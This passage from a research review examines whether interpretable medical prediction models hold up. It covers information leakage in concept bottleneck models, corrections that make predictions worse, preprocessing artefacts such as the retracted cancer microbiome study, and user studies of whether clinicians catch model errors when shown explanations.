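They conclude that the notes reduced leakage, because leakage between concepts fell and task leakage didn't change materially. But average task leakage rose by about two-thirds, going up for eight concepts and down for four. Parisini and colleagues' rule for comparing two models doesn't rank them when the measures clearly move in opposite directions. Without confidence intervals, we can't tell whether either change is more than chance. All of these figures are small on a scale from 0 to 1.

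Narain and colleagues also cite the mutual information between the predicted and the true diagnosis, which rose from 0.08 to 0.21. This is another measure of accuracy, and leakage would raise it too.

The names of the new concepts also need checking. When Narain and colleagues added the note concepts one at a time, pneumonia helped most, raising accuracy to 0.76. Experts found pneumonia in about 40% of patients, but the reported error rates imply that Llama 3 found it in about 69%. The "pneumonia" concept may therefore be closer to "the notes mention some kind of lung trouble", which could be why it is useful for finding ARDS.

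Another concept is the language model's overall assessment, based on discharge summaries, of whether the patient had ARDS. The clinician who assigned the diagnoses had also read the patients' notes, so this concept is nearly a second opinion on the outcome. In one case, Llama 3 wrongly inferred ARDS, and correcting that concept fixed the prediction, but a doctor who made that correction would be supplying the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict.

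### Why accurate concepts do not make a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a feature when its concept can be recovered from it and doesn't penalize it for containing other information. A feature could even encode the whole image and still meet this requirement. High concept accuracy therefore shows that a feature contains its concept without ruling out that it contains other information.

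One proposed remedy adds a penalty during training. A small second model predicts each feature from the true concept, and the penalty increases with the difference between the feature and that prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the feature towards +3 in everyone who has the concept and towards −3 in everyone else. It would pull the feature towards the same value for the two biopsy patients, so the feature would carry less hidden information.

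REFINE has the same gap because its regression ties stabilised mood to baseline mood but doesn't keep out information from the other items. The penalty would be hard to apply to REFINE because it needs the true value of each concept. Using the raw answers as the true values would push the preprocessor towards returning them unchanged, including their noise.

A layer of named concepts can also have almost no influence on the prediction. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) examined image models in which one matrix turns an image's embedding into concept scores and a second turns those scores into a prediction. Applying two matrices in a row is equivalent to applying a single matrix, so the named layer is mathematically redundant. When they replaced sensible concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", or with terms from Roman law, the model still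 classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-category task.

Their remedy is a nonlinear encoder, which prevents the two matrices from merging but doesn't guarantee that the middle layer matters. For example, REFINE's first stage is a nonlinear forest, but its decoder still cancels out of the forecast.

### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage would make these models impractical. A list of concepts is complete if the raw input adds no information about the outcome once the concepts are known, but real lists are rarely complete. A model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will do badly if it is restricted to the concepts it has. On a collection of bird photographs, performance dropped more in the models that limited task leakage when concepts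 were missing.

He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, he would train the model to predict well when every concept is set to its true value. He also objects to the claim that leakage makes a model uninterpretable, because people who claim this seldom define "uninterpretable". And if the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

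The argument about accuracy is convincing. If the biopsy model can detect that a cancer has spread, discarding that information could harm patients. But benign leakage is defined by how the model performs, and a doctor inspecting the model can't tell whether the extra information concerns the spread of the cancer or the hospital that took the biopsy. Either could improve predictions in the hospitals that supplied the training data, and in both cases the model could still respond well to corrections there. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry, but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general.

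It would be better for a doctor if the extra information had its own input, labelled something like "other findings in the image". She still wouldn't know what it contained, but she would know how much it contributed to each prediction, and the named concepts would be less likely to carry it.

### Corrections that make a prediction worse

Doctors won't usually check every concept, and correcting only some of them, even accurately, can make a prediction worse. Suppose a model scores fluid in the lungs and scarring as 0 or 1 each, then adds the two to get a severity score. A patient has scarring but no fluid, and the model predicts fluid but no scarring. Its total of 1 is still correct because the two errors cancel. If the doctor changes fluid to 0 but doesn't notice the missing scarring, the total falls to 0, which is wrong.

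In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting his formal conditions for benign leakage and still perform much worse when someone corrects its concepts. This happens because the head learns to combine the concept scores, including their errors, with the leaked information. A correction changes the scores but not the leaked information, so the head receives a combination that may not have appeared in training.

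One test used bird photographs with 50 concepts each and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga's training method worked when all 50 were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model was worse at some point than it had been with no corrections. A further penalty on corrections that increase the error reduced this to 51.4%. The 91.2% figure overstates the problem because it includes tiny increases in error. The largest average increase at any point was only 0.0054 in log loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes most.

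A month later, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *When Lower Harm Misleads* that a model can avoid harmful corrections by ignoring all corrections. They used breast ultrasound images from three sources, and a radiologist could correct six features of each lesion, such as its shape and margin. They compared training on the average result of a correction with training on the worst result.

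In all 21 comparisons between models that started from identical predictions, corrections did less harm to the models trained on the worst result. They also helped those models less, and the lost benefit was always larger than the avoided harm. For the three models tested on the source they were trained on, harm fell by 0.008, 0.020 and 0.039 in log loss, and benefit fell by 0.017, 0.039 and 0.073.

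They also repeated the October experiment. The penalty again reduced the share of harmful orders by about 40 percentage points, but log loss was higher in all 80 sets of concepts, almost entirely because the models made worse predictions before anyone corrected them. Harm is measured relative to those uncorrected predictions, so corrections look safer when the predictions are worse.

The ultrasound result is weaker evidence than 21 out of 21 comparisons suggests, because the comparisons share images and models. The models also predicted the lesion features poorly. An independent test on 146 cases found a difference in the same direction, but its result was compatible with no difference.

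The same danger exists in REFINE. The earlier patient had raw scores of 2 for sad mood and 0 for low energy, and stabilised scores of 0.40 and 0.32. If the psychiatrist confirms with the patient that their energy is average and overwrites its stabilised score with 0, the decoder forecasts 3.33 × 0.40 = 1.33 for mood instead of 0.8, and −1.67 × 0.40 = −0.67 for energy instead of 0.4. Both forecasts are worse because the decoder's weights rely on the two stabilised scores moving together. A clinic should let psychiatrists correct raw answers and rerun the preprocessor, but not edit stabilised scores.

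### When normalisation tagged the tumours

In these models, the extra information enters the features while a network is learning. It can also enter during preprocessing, as it did in a well-known cancer study.

In 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* in *Nature*. They searched genetic sequences from thousands of patients with 33 types of cancer for traces of bacteria and viruses. Machine-learning models using only these traces could distinguish many of the cancers with nearly perfect accuracy. The result suggested that a blood test for microbial DNA might detect cancer.

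Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found two serious errors. First, most of the sequences the team had identified as bacterial were human. Second, normalisation, which was supposed to make samples from different laboratories comparable, had given each type of tumour its own artificial signature. For example, the raw data from adrenal cancers contained no trace of Hepandensovirus, a group of viruses that infect shrimp, but after normalisation its values set those cancers apart from the others.

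A common normalisation formula can turn a column of zeros into values that identify a tumour. The method the team used, called voom, adds 0.5 to each count, divides by the sample's total in millions of reads, and takes the logarithm to base 2. For a microbe with a count of zero, a sample with 1 million reads gets log₂(0.5/1) = −1, and a sample with 4 million reads gets log₂(0.5/4) = −3. If one laboratory had handled most of the adrenal cancers and sequenced its samples more deeply, a value of −3 would point to adrenal cancer. These totals are invented, and the real signature may have arisen in a later step that adjusts for differences between laboratories.

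Testing on held-out samples doesn't expose this error if those samples go through the same normalisation, because they carry the same signatures. The original team defended its findings, but *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. By then, according to Gihawi and colleagues, more than a dozen other studies had used the data.

### Global signal regression

Brain-imaging researchers have argued for years about global signal regression, a preprocessing step that may create the pattern they are looking for. They scan people at rest and study which brain regions' activity rises and falls together. Breathing and head movement affect the whole brain at once. Global signal regression removes this shared component by averaging the signal over the brain and subtracting from each region's signal the part that the average predicts.

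The adjusted signals then add up to zero at every moment, so no region can be positively correlated with all the others. If three regions have equally variable signals that correlate with each other at 0.5, global signal regression changes each correlation to −0.5. A researcher who saw only the processed data could conclude that the regions work in opposition.

In 2005, Michael Fox and colleagues reported brain networks that appeared to oppose each other in this way. Kevin Murphy and colleagues argued in 2009 that global signal regression could have produced the negative correlations, and Fox and colleagues replied that it couldn't explain all of them. Murphy and Fox concluded in a joint 2017 review, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity MRI*, that no single choice is right for every question. Practice still varies. *How Reliable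 Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (2026), for example, skips global signal regression and removes signals from the brain's white matter and fluid instead.

### Which safeguards work for questionnaires

Strobl modelled REFINE on preprocessing in genomics and brain imaging. Researchers in both fields have learned to distrust this step, and some of their safeguards would also work for questionnaire data.

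REFINE withholds the outcomes of test patients from its preprocessor, so the preprocessor can't write an unknown outcome into a new patient's data. It can only move information from one item in that data to another.

For patients used in training, however, the stabilised scores partly reflect their own later answers. If a hospital shared those scores as cleaned baseline data, other researchers would find that the scores predict the follow-up suspiciously well, and the error could spread as it did with the cancer data. As with a refitted decoder, the remedy is to compute each patient's scores using only trees trained without that patient.

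Murphy and Fox's dispute suggests running the analysis with and without the disputed step. For REFINE, an analyst would fit an ordinary linear model to the raw answers and compare its conclusions with those from the stabilised items. If low energy looks like a bad sign in one model and a good sign in the other, the preprocessing caused the difference.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) used an untrained network as a negative control when testing how well the features of brain-scan models reveal where a scan was made. Site scored 0.93 to 0.95 in the deeper layers, compared with 0.43 for the best clinical target. The untrained network also scored 0.95 for site, so the site information was in the scans and didn't come from training. With REFINE, an analyst could try to identify a patient's clinic from the raw answers and then from each stabilised item. If stabilised restlessness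 reveals the clinic much better than raw restlessness does, the stabilised item's name is misleading.

An even simpler control is an extra item that patients answer by tossing a coin at each visit. Suppose 300 patients twice complete a questionnaire containing only sad mood and the coin toss. Chance could easily give later mood a weight of 0.05 in reconstructing the first coin toss. The preprocessor then learns to predict 0.05 times later mood, plus a small, unpredictable contribution from the later coin toss. If the two mood scores have a correlation of 0.5, the stabilised coin toss is 0.025 times baseline mood.

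The coin toss score has become a scaled-down copy of the mood answer, much as the shrimp virus became a marker for adrenal cancer. Forecasts are unaffected because the decoder cancels the weight. But displaying the scores in standard deviations would scale the copy back up, and a psychiatrist would see a patient with severe sadness and an equally extreme coin toss. The problem is visible in the raw standard deviations, which are 0.025 for the coin toss and 0.25 for mood. Anyone who displays stabilised scores should also report the raw standard deviations, because a real item with little stability between visits could behave similarly.

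Other safeguards depend on knowledge that psychiatrists don't have. Imaging researchers can record a person's breathing and check how much of the signal it explains. Microbiologists can run blank samples that contain no tissue, and any microbe that turns up must be contamination. Psychiatrists have no equivalent of a blank sample. A microbiologist can also see that a shrimp virus doesn't belong in an adrenal tumour, but every item on a depression questionnaire is a plausible predictor of depression. Even if REFINE changes a raw score of zero, that doesn't prove the new value is wrong, because REFINE is supposed to change answers that look unreliable.

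Strobl mentions that psychiatrists can reduce noise when they collect answers by using structured interviews, training raters, and having two people score the same patient and resolve their disagreements. These steps happen before anyone knows how the patient will fare, so they can't add information about the outcome to the data. But most of them require a rater, and patients fill out the QIDS-SR themselves.

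For a self-report scale, a clinic could ask patients to repeat the questionnaire within a few days and train the preprocessor on the second set of answers instead of the week-twelve follow-up. The stabilised items would then describe what is steady over a few days, and the preprocessor would learn them without data on who later improved. The analyst would have to fit the decoder to the week-twelve answers separately, and the forecasts could be less accurate because REFINE's cancellation would no longer apply. But the coefficients would relate a patient's present state to their later one, and a poor fit would show that the stabilised items were missing something.

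## Whether people catch a model's errors when they can see its workings

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on somebody noticing a problem, such as a coefficient with the wrong sign or a stabilised score that doesn't fit the patient. Several research groups have tested whether people notice such problems, usually by mixing wrong predictions with correct ones.

Their results are easy to misread because an explanation can "help" in four ways. Suppose a psychiatrist sees a model's forecast for a patient.

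- She understands the model if she can work out what it will forecast for the next patient.
- She trusts it if she says that she would rely on it, usually on a rating scale.
- She agrees with it if her own forecast ends up close to the model's.
- She catches its errors if she departs from it on the patients it gets wrong and stays with it on the others.

Measuring whether people catch a model's errors requires counting both the wrong forecasts they reject and the right ones they accept, since a psychiatrist who rejected every forecast would also reject all the wrong ones. Overall accuracy can't replace these counts. If she is right 70% of the time alone and the model is right 80% of the time, she can gain 10 percentage points by copying it without catching any errors.

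### Apartment prices with the coefficients on show

The closest test of a readable linear step comes from outside medicine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

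In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, some of them with no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-input model when it was shown as a black box. They said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

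The researchers chose the last apartment so that the model would overprice it. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the coefficients had the cause of the error on the screen, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction.

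A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same result. In the third, with 1,000 people, everyone priced all the apartments alone before hearing about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. There was no significant difference among those who did get it.

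Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients gave people too much to take in, so they didn't notice that the apartment was unusual. That would explain why the warning helped and why the eight-input model with visible coefficients produced the worst results on several measures. But two coefficients aren't much to take in. People may instead have seen a reason for the high price (three bathrooms at $350,000 each) and accepted it. The warning would help in that case too, because it directed people to take the unusual layout into account.

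REFINE's decoder has 256 coefficients, so it would be much harder to read than the eight-input apartment model, and some of the signs would probably look wrong to readers. Even the apartment model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, to adjust for bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that this confused some participants or looked like a mistake.

The experiments also give a good reason to make coefficients readable. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment because the coefficients showed them where the model would fail. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A hospital could likewise benefit from having an analyst study a model for an afternoon, even if users with a minute for each case notice nothing. For REFINE, however, the analyst would have to study the forest as well as the decoder.

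### A follow-up with bicycles

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) ran the most similar later experiment, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, though it wasn't designed as a replication. They asked 280 people to predict a bicycle rental scheme's hourly demand from the weather and the time. The model was additive, with six curves, and about half of the participants saw them. Everyone learned that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190.

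Seeing the curves had no significant effect on whether people chose to use the model or on how accurate their final predictions were. People were more willing to use the model when they were allowed to adjust its predictions. There were no planted mistakes to catch, so these results are evidence about agreement with the model.

Sixty-eight participants predicted better than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can spot and correct a model's shortcomings. Some of the 67 were probably lucky, because anyone making small changes to 20 predictions has a fair chance of slightly improving the average.

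### Concepts that people can correct

Concept bottleneck models should make errors easier to find because a person can compare each named concept with the case. Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested this with 705 people in two studies (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026). Their models used a neural network and a set of classifiers to detect six concepts, followed by a logistic regression. They trained the concept detectors and the regression independently, which limits leakage.

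In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species was in a photograph, using concepts such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them. One group had no help, a second saw only the model's answer, a third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change the concepts and watch the answer update. The concepts appeared as blue or grey boxes rather than as a list of coefficients.

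| Share of correct answers | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The email experiment provides the best evidence in this field that seeing a model's workings can help people catch its errors. On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. The published averages imply that both groups were right on about 87% of the emails the model got right, so the improvement didn't come from distrusting the model in general. But the result is fragile, because each person saw only two wrong answers and the p-value was 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons.

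On the birds that the model misidentified, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The averages imply that accuracy on these birds was about 69% for people with no help, 55% for people who saw only the model's answer, and 50% for people who saw the concepts, though rounding could move each figure by nearly 5 points. The gain in overall accuracy came mostly from people agreeing with the model, which was usually right. On the birds it identified correctly, people who saw the concepts scored 90% and people with no help scored 74%.

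Being able to change the concepts helped less than one might expect, partly because 36% of the people who had the option with emails, and 35% with birds, never used it. Overall, people with the option changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correctly detected ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. With birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. With emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept is present, the figures were 22% and 9%. Even the people who made changes corrected only about half of the wrong bird concepts and a third of the wrong email concepts.

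In the bird study, people were right more often when they had changed a concept (88%) than when they hadn't (79%). This may be because those who used the feature were paying more attention. Bogani and colleagues doubt that attention explains everything, because leaving out the people who never used the feature improved the results for birds but not for emails.

People who changed concepts rated the model lower on one of the eight trust questions, whether it could outperform a novice. They had just seen it make a mistake about a bird's chest, so lower trust may have been sensible. A developer who measured success by trust would have counted the lower rating against the design.

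### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

None of the participants so far were clinicians, who know far more about the cases and might notice errors that laypeople miss. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, alone or in combination.

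Each clinician saw two patients without a model's prediction, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

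| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did a lot of damage, and the heat maps repaired only an estimated 2.3 points of it (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are compatible with the heat maps repairing more than half the damage or adding slightly to it, so the experiment doesn't prove that they are useless.

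The heat maps for the model that relied on age highlighted bone instead of lung, because bone density falls as people get older. To catch the error, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was irrelevant to pneumonia and conclude that the prediction was unsound. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, so many weren't looking for bias.

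An additive model would include a line such as "aged 80 or over: higher risk", which would be much easier to object to than a patch of colour on a collarbone in a heat map. REFINE's decoder has no row for age, so a psychiatrist reading it would be less likely to find this age bias than the clinicians who had the heat maps.

### Explanations that persuade

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The model was right about ten and wrong about two. Everybody saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, some saw similar photographs, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how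 much accuracy changed, in percentage points, from the first answers people gave without the model.

| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations did best in the last column, apparently because they made people agree with the model more, whether or not it was right, as the other two columns show. This helped only because the model was right ten times out of twelve. If written explanations changed agreement by the same amounts with a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, they would do worse than no explanation.

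GPT-4V wrote the explanations after receiving another model's prediction, so they didn't describe that model's workings either. When the model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A readable model's coefficients would show how it made its prediction, but the apartment experiments suggest that people can also be persuaded by a true account of a bad prediction.

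Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list to choose from. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone added 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation added 17.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author says "a bad explanation gets caught" because clinicians check the model against their own training.

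The data don't support very well the claim that physicians catch the model's errors, because physicians who start at 11.5% accuracy have almost no accuracy to lose. If a physician would have misdiagnosed a rash anyway and then copies the model's wrong answer, her accuracy doesn't fall, even though she hasn't caught the error.

The study's measure of deference has the same weakness. It labels people deferential if they missed every case the model missed. Each physician saw two or three such cases on average. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician who ignored the model would miss all of them about three-quarters of the time and be labeled deferential. This could also explain much of the finding that deferential participants were worse at the task to begin with. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same photographs is more helpful. The students relied on the model more than the physicians did,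 which suggests that expertise gives some protection.

The order mattered in this experiment, as it did with the apartments. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share labelled deferential was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the model's answer before making their own diagnosis. Final accuracy didn't depend on the order, so asking clinicians to make their own diagnosis first is promising but unproven.

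### Psychiatrists choosing an antidepressant

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to REFINE's setting. The participants were 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each chose a drug for a series of invented patients with depression, five times without advice and 12 times with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and a third were wrong, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

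Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice, and only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant.

Some recommendations came with an explanation. One kind listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation, much as a readable model might list its largest contributions. Wrong advice with this list gave the lowest score of all, 0.262, significantly below the score with no advice, so the list clearly failed to protect the clinicians. It may or may not have made wrong advice more dangerous, because wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298 and the two confidence intervals overlap a good deal.

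The clinicians could not have told from their own ratings that the advice was wrong. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 both with no advice and with wrong advice plus the list. They didn't rate wrong advice as significantly less useful when it came with the list.

The clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. The recommendations alone would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians who received them averaged 0.356, no better than without them. Those who knew machine learning best rated the recommendations as more useful than other clinicians did, but their choices matched the recommendation only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about machine learning. Each recommendation supposedly came from a different model, so nobody could learn from experience how reliable any one model was.

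### Confidence is easier to raise

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which measurements matter most. The clinicians became more confident and found the work less demanding, but their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians questioned the system's evidence more actively than junior ones, though with only 16 participants it is hard to tell what effect this had.

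*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) is more relevant to two-stage models. It tested a system whose first stage is a neural network that looks for the characteristics dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. The last step is a rule anyone can apply, which classifies a lesion as melanoma if it has at least two of these characteristics. This amounts to a linear model with a weight of 1 on every characteristic. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions first without help, then with the system's diagnoses, and then with its explanations as well. The explanations increased their confidence and their trust in the system. Because the explanations always came last, some of the extra confidence could be due to practice.

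A 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* compared SHAP values with explanations written by clinicians. It measured whether clinicians accepted the advice but not whether the advice was correct, so it can't show which kind of explanation helps them reject a bad recommendation.

Accuracy is harder to improve with explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing a model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

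Readable contributions might help people catch a simpler kind of error, a wrongly recorded input. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a linear model that showed hospital staff what had contributed to each prediction. If a nurse had recorded the wrong breathing rate, a doctor could see that the prediction depended on it and discount the result. This is a plausible argument, not an experimental result. It also requires the contributions to refer to what the nurse recorded. The terms in REFINE's decoder refer to stabilised items instead, so they wouldn't point back to a wrongly entered answer.

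### What nobody has tried

| Study | Participants | What they could see | Readable linear last step | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 laypeople | Coefficients | Yes | Worse in three experiments unless warned, no difference in one |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 280 laypeople | Curves | No, a sum of curves | Not tested |
| Bogani and colleagues | 705 laypeople | Detected concepts | Yes, but shown without coefficients | Better with emails, unclear with birds |
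| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Heat maps | No | No significant change |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 laypeople, 153 physicians | Heat maps, similar photographs or text | No | Worse for laypeople with text, unclear for physicians |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | Short lists of reasons | No, invented advice | No sign of protection |

Two of the designs, the concept models and the melanoma system, have a learned nonlinear stage followed by a linear one. In both, the first stage outputs features that a person can check by looking, such as a striped chest. None of these experiments tested a preprocessor and decoder like REFINE's, where the first stage returns an altered version of the patient's answers, and none showed clinicians a table of coefficients.

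The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Psychiatrists could read real baseline questionnaires from STAR\*D, write down their own forecasts for week eight, see the model's, and then revise theirs. The patients' answers at week eight would show which forecasts were right. Some of the model's forecasts would come from a version with a planted fault, such as the intake nurse's tag described earlier. One group would see only the model's forecasts, a second would also see the decoder, a third the stabilised scores, and a fourth the contribution of each raw answer. The researchers would count how often each group corrected the faulty forecasts and how often it made the sound ones worse.

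Reliably detecting an improvement as large as the one with emails, from 55% to 68%, would take about 216 independent judgments of faulty forecasts in each group. If each psychiatrist judged four, each group would need somewhat more than 54 people, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Jacobs and colleagues recruited their clinicians through social media in two days and gave each a $20 gift card. When the fault is in the forest, the group with the decoder should do no better than the group with only the forecasts. If the group with the decoder felt more confident anyway, the decoder would be doing harm.

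## What researchers and regulators ask of an inspectable model

A hospital considering a model like REFINE has no user studies of this design to consult, so it has to rely on researchers' arguments and regulators' rules. Researchers disagree about how much of a medical model people should be able to read. Regulators mostly ask whether the user has enough information to question the result.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read throughout

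Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use models simple enough to read instead of explaining complicated ones afterwards. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether a given patient is among the other 10%.

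This objection is strong against LIME, which only approximates the model, but weaker against TreeSHAP, whose values are exact but hide interactions. Rudin also objects that an explanation can omit so much that it no longer makes sense, and this applies to TreeSHAP.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about each person, but Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences are about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. A long list of inputs also makes typing errors more likely. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 17% of forms with REFINE's 18 inputs.

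Rudin also says that simple models usually perform about as well as forests and neural networks on structured data with meaningful features "after preprocessing". She means preprocessing in which analysts build features with clear meanings, look at the results, and revise the features. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. REFINE instead preprocesses the data with a random forest, which Rudin lists among the complex models. A two-stage model would satisfy her only if people could understand the first stage too.

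She suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. If we count REFINE as a black box because of its forest, this rule would exclude it on STAR\*D, where the additive model forecast better, but allow it on NAPLS-3, where REFINE did better at most dates. The weaker rule would only require developers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Strobl already does this for an additive model and an ordinary linear one.

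The additive model isn't very readable by Rudin's standards either. With 18 inputs and 16 forecast items, it can have up to 288 curves for each date, and she cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once. A model that used four or five answers to forecast each item would be closer to what she wants, but Strobl's comparison didn't include one.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

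The best reply to Rudin is that some readable models predict worse, and that their errors harm patients. How often this happens is an empirical question.

In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. They found no average difference in AUC in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, but machine learning had a clear advantage in the 137 with a high risk of bias, equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to 0.81. Much of the apparent benefit of machine learning may therefore have come from poor study design. The estimate of no difference is imprecise, though. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval for machine learning would run from about 0.71 to 0.78.

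*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) did find a gap when predicting falls among 245,614 people over 50 in south-east Scotland. The initial Cox model, which uses a weighted sum to predict how soon something will happen, had a C-index of 0.805, and a random forest reached 0.820.

They then used SHAP to identify the patterns the forest had learned and added them to the Cox model. The new version dropped 22 of the 58 inputs and gained 221 interactions. Its C-index was 0.815, which closed two-thirds of the gap.

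Yan and colleagues say this approach gives clinicians a model as auditable as a standard risk score, but that claim is hard to accept. The improved model has more than 250 coefficients, about as many as REFINE's decoder. Its interactions come from ten variables, including age, and each variable appears in about 22 interactions on average. A doctor who wanted the effect of age would have to add up many terms, but she could do it because every coefficient applies to something in the patient's record.

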